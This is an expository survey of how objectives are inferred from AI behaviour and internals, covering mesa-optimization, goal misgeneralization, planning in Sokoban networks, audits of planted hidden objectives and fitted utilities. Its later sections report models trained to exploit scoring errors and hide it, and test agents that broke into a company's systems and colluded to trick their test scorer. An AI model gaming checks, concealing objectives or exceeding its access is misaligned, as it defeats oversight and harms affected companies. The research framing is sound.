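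The score also depends on which utility functions are allowed. If any function of the whole history is allowed, Shah's construction gives the maximum score to every deterministic rule, including that of the twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goal-directedness with respect to particular variables, such as the temperature of a room or the result of a game. The score then measures how well preferences over those variables predict behaviour. A high score is still compatible with several utility functions, since all those that favour the same options predict the same choices.

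A description can predict a system's behaviour well and still be wrong about what causes it. Okasha gives the example of *Portia* spiders, which hunt other spiders and can make long detours to reach them. They seem to scan the terrain and plan a route, which they follow even when the prey is out of sight. Experiments showed that the spider chooses its direction at each moment according to whether it sees horizontal lines. In its usual surroundings, this rule leads it to the prey by the most direct route available, so a description in terms of planning would predict its path very well. Okasha suspects that if goal-directed processes have anything in common, it is an internal state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour.

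## Objectives read from behaviour and objectives represented inside trained models (2019–2026)

A trained neural network that reliably reaches a goal may contain a representation of that goal, or only rules that happen to lead there. The same question arises with the *Portia* spider. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the two cases separate names in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

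### Two kinds of objective

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for weights that give a low loss. The trained network usually isn't one, but it could learn to run its own search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best. It would then be a mesa-optimizer, and the objective used in its search would be its mesa-objective. Nobody programs the mesa-objective; training favours networks that score well on the training tasks, and networks with different mesa-objectives may score equally well.

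A system's behavioural objective is the one its behaviour appears to optimize, or more exactly the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer. Arguably every system has one, even a bottle cap, but it may be as uninformative as Shah's utility function for the twitching robot. By contrast, a system has a mesa-objective only if it performs an internal search.

A Lyapunov function is read from behaviour, because the system's motion alone determines whether a function qualifies. The orbital derivative depends on the velocity at each state, not on the mechanism that produces it. Two machines that move in the same way therefore have the same Lyapunov functions, however different they are inside. Adding the machines' internal variables to the state would make them different systems, but a Lyapunov function on the larger space would still only describe how those variables move, not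 whether any of them represents a goal.

### A planner and a table in the same grid

Two machines move one cell at a time on a three-by-three grid. The top row is A, B and C, the middle row is D, E and F, and the bottom row is G, H and I. The goal is C, and a wall fills E.

The planner looks at the grid before each move, works out how many steps each cell is from C, and moves to a neighbouring cell that is closer to C. It breaks ties in favour of moving up. The other machine has a table of seven moves that somebody copied from the planner, one for each cell except C and E.

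| Cell | Move in the table | Steps to C, wall at E | Steps to C, wall at B | Planner's move, wall at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 2 | 4 | down |
| B | right | 1 | wall | |
| D | up | 3 | 3 | right |
| E | none | wall | 2 | right |
| F | up | 1 | 1 | up |
| G | up | 4 | 4 | up |
| H | right | 3 | 3 | up |
| I | up | 2 | 2 | up |

With the wall at E, the two machines follow the same trajectories. From G, both go through D, A and B to C. The number of steps to C falls by 1 at each move, so it is a Lyapunov function for both machines, as is every other function that falls along these paths.

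If the wall is moved from E to B and the machines are left unchanged, the machine with the table goes from G to D and then A, where it pushes against the wall forever. The planner goes from G through D, E and F to C.

The old Lyapunov function is misleading here. Along the table machine's path it takes the values 4, 3, 2, 2, 2 and so on. It never rises, so it still serves as a Lyapunov function for that machine, even though the machine misses the goal. A planner that starts at A first moves to D, which raises the old function from 2 to 3. The planner therefore needs a new Lyapunov function, although its goal has not changed.

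No recording from the old grid, however long, could have distinguished the machines, because both make the same move in every cell. We can tell them apart by changing what a move leads to, without changing the machines. Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, described in the previous section, relies on the same kind of change.

A machine could pass this test without planning, by using a larger table that lists seven moves for each of the eight possible positions of the wall. To rule this out, one can look inside the machine or test it on more layouts than it could store in a table. An 8-by-8 board with a fixed goal has about 9 × 10¹⁸ possible wall patterns.

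### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) applied this kind of test to trained agents. In the video game CoinRun, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "go right" predicted the same behaviour. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still competently avoiding obstacles.

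Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

These experiments identify a behavioural objective, but they do not show that the agent represents "go right" as a goal, since a reflex to run right and jump over obstacles would produce the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues also found that the part of the agent that chooses actions had learned a direction as its substitute for the coin, while the part that predicts reward had learned a location. Someone who looked inside this agent for its objective might therefore find two candidates.

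### Plans inside Sokoban networks

The best evidence of planning inside a trained network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network on it by trial and error, without giving it a model of the game or a planning procedure. The network solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested that it was planning. It also has about 1.29 million weights, far too few to store a move for every possible board.

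Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square, these probes predicted in which direction the agent would next enter it and in which direction a box would next leave it, and they did so far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers made the network wait five steps, the plans they decoded became more accurate during the wait.

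Information can be present in a network without affecting what it does, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's activity. They built levels with a short and a long solution, and added the probes' vectors to the activity to make the network represent the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the network then solved the level the long way.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on ordinary difficult levels. Their probe predicted box moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan directly from individual channels of the network, without probes. In both studies, an intervention counted as successful if it switched the next move to a chosen alternative.

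| Intervention | Agent's moves | Box moves |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues, last layer | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| The same with random vectors | 27.8% | 4.1% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | 20.7% | 82.5% |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | 53.2% | 86.3% |

The results for boxes agree well. Those for the agent's own moves are lower on ordinary levels, partly because the agent's channels matter only when it is not pushing a box. The 2024 figures are also best-case results, since they count a success if any alternative direction works. For a single given direction, the box intervention succeeded 49.3% of the time. When the researchers stopped steering the network towards a bad plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

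Together, these experiments are strong evidence that the network represents a plan and acts on it. Bush and colleagues also show examples in which the plan changes as walls appear and disappear, a test that the table machine failed.

### What the Sokoban network wants

Representing a plan is not the same as representing an objective. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network does not search in the full sense, because they found no representation of how good each competing plan was. The 2025 paper traces the mechanism in more detail and reaches a different conclusion.

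Each channel in that account holds one number per square. A high number means a box on that square will move in the channel's direction. The network's weights extend chains of high numbers forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, a few squares at a time. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a chain and erase it. If two directions compete on a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Wiping the memory of the 59 channels that carry paths lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

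Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a mesa-optimizer. It generates competing partial plans and selects among them, which meets much of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it is less clear whether it represents an objective explicitly. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for each step, so shorter solutions earn more reward, and the network prefers them. But its channels do not record a path's length. The network generally chooses the shorter path because that path's chain reaches the box first, and the researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two paths. The network's behavioural objective therefore includes a preference for short paths that the network does not represent as a value.

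In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined similar methods to study a language model that moves through a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. The researchers argue that behaviour alone is not enough to attribute a goal, since a model may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal.

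### Audits of planted behaviour

Researchers can plant an objective in a language model and then test whether others can find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that score models' answers. They then gave the model to four teams that did not know this, and three identified the objective.

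Auditing one model gives little evidence of how well such audits work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore produced 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. Another language model questioned each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

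| Auditor's tools | Success |
|---|---|
| conversation only | 35.5% |
| varied prompts for continuing raw text | 58.0% |
| varied prompts for writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| varied prompts with the start of the answer supplied | 51.6% |
| pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work from outside the model, using a second model to generate many different prompts. Tools that read or change internal activity helped a little with some models trained on documents and hardly at all with those trained on conversations. Some internal tools produced useful evidence that the auditor failed to use, which partly explains the low scores.

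The scores also depend heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of audits of models trained on documents, but in far fewer audits of the other models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise reports that the training method strongly affects how interpretable such models are. Success on planted behaviours is therefore an uncertain guide to objectives that arise by themselves. Finding a behaviour also does not show that the model has a mesa-objective, because a model may flatter people without searching for flattering answers.

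### Utilities fitted to choices

A different approach is to fit a function to a model's choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty or the gift of a horse. They then fitted a utility to each outcome so that the larger the difference between two utilities, the more predictable the choice. They report that more capable models have more coherent utilities, and interpret these utilities as emerging values.

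A good fit is informative here because it was not guaranteed, unlike the existence of a Lyapunov function for a stable system. A model could easily have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and such a loop would rule out a good fit, as in the five-state example for Conley's theorem.

But a model might rank outcomes coherently because it pursues them, or only because it reproduces consistent opinions from its training data. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried to separate these explanations. They first confirmed the earlier result with seven models, for which the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. Judges who did not see the promised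 outcome compared the submissions.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first did better |
|---|---|
| an outcome the model ranks high, instead of low | 51.2% |
| an appeal to make an effort, instead of none | 76.8% |
| a harmful outcome, instead of none | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when asked to, but did not do so for the sake of outcomes they had ranked highly. This is evidence against reading the utilities as general motives. The utilities may still have some influence, since a model may not take an imaginary sponsor seriously, and a preference might affect which action it chooses without affecting how well it writes.

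*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates a model's preferences from its choices between actions with uncertain results. The estimated preferences describe the model's later actions much better than its stated preferences do. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that reversing the order of the options or negating a statement makes answers less consistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a given person would value various flights, apartments and hotels, and found that no single utility function came close to fitting the answers. Those answers concern somebody else's preferences, so they do not contradict Mazeika and colleagues, but they show that a model's numerical judgments can be less coherent than its choices between pairs.

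### A potential fitted to transitions

*Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to fitting a Lyapunov function to a language model. It treats an agent as a Markov chain in which the model generates each state from the previous one. In one task, the state is a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1, B = 2 and so on), and the model must produce another such word.

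They propose that these chains are approximately reversible, a property also known as detailed balance. There is then a potential V with

ln(P(f→g) / P(g→f)) = V(f) − V(g)

for every pair of states f and g, where P is the probability of a transition and a constant scale factor is absorbed into V. This can be tested without knowing V. Around any loop of three states, the product of the three probabilities must be the same in both directions. Song and colleagues found 140 such loops for one model, and the two products agreed within the measurement error. For a second agent, which proposes formulas to fit data, they estimated V from about 50,000 transitions. The two sides of the equation had a correlation of 0.92, although part of this agreement comes from fitting a separate value of V to each of 7,484 states.

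Song and colleagues suggest that V reflects how far the model perceives a state to be from the goal, but detailed balance has simpler explanations. If a model draws every word from the same fixed distribution, regardless of the current word, then P(f→g) depends only on g and every loop passes the test exactly. In that case, V is minus the logarithm of how often the model produces each word. For any reversible chain, V equals minus the logarithm of the steady-state probability, up to a constant, so it has the same form as the potential that Chaudhari and Soatto defined for training.

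V is also not a Lyapunov function in general. Song and colleagues note that it would be one if no transition raised it. But in a reversible chain, an agent that can go from f to g can also go back, so if V falls in one direction, it rises in the other. In the steady state, the agent moves in both directions equally often, so V rises as often as it falls.

For the agent that proposes formulas, Song and colleagues also searched for an explicit expression for the potential V. Of the 9,769 transitions with a probability above 5%, 69.6% lowered V and 25.8% raised it. Some excess of falls is expected because, under detailed balance, the move between two states that lowers V is more likely than the reverse move. The data therefore support approximate reversibility in these tasks, and V summarizes which states the agent favours, but the data do not show that the model computes V or anything like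 it.

### Motives in messages and reasoning

Language-model agents also leave written evidence about their objectives. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the agents' actions, messages to one another and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary of the same title that the agents found a general way to cheat on their test within four hours, then worked together for days to trick the test's scorer into accepting such cheats.

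The break-in alone would also fit other motives, so what the agents wrote adds information that their actions don't provide. But their writing is still output from the same model, and it reveals a motive only to the extent that it influenced what they did next.

### Whether the inside matters for risk

One position is that we can predict what a system will do in new situations only from its internal representations. The main reason, given by Hubinger and colleagues, is that a network's actions no longer depend on the training reward after training, so in unfamiliar conditions a mesa-optimizer pursues its mesa-objective. If we know that the planner searches for routes to C, we can predict its path in an untested grid. A system might also behave well in tests because good behaviour serves some other goal, in which case more of the same tests would not reveal that goal.

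This is too strong if taken literally. Moving the coin in CoinRun was enough to predict where the agent would go, without looking inside the agent. The plan represented in the Sokoban network explains the network's preference for short paths only if we also know how the network builds the plan. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

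The opposite position is that risk depends on what a system reliably does, regardless of its internal mechanism. An agent that runs past the coin fails equally badly whether it follows a reflex or a plan, and a harmful reflex can be as persistent as a plan. More varied training corrected the failure in CoinRun without requiring a theory of the agent's goals. A Lyapunov function can prove convergence from every state in a region without reference to the mechanism.

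But that proof applies only to one set of equations, or to a stated range of disturbances, which may not include moving a wall. The behavioural position is strongest where people can specify the conditions a system will meet and check its behaviour across them. Elsewhere, calling the behaviour stable is an extrapolation, and knowing the mechanism is one of the better reasons to trust that extrapolation. Taufeeque and colleagues used their account of how a Sokoban network extends paths to make it work beyond its training. They made the responsible weights 1.4 times as strong, which allowed the network, trained on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 level. They consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize any goal.
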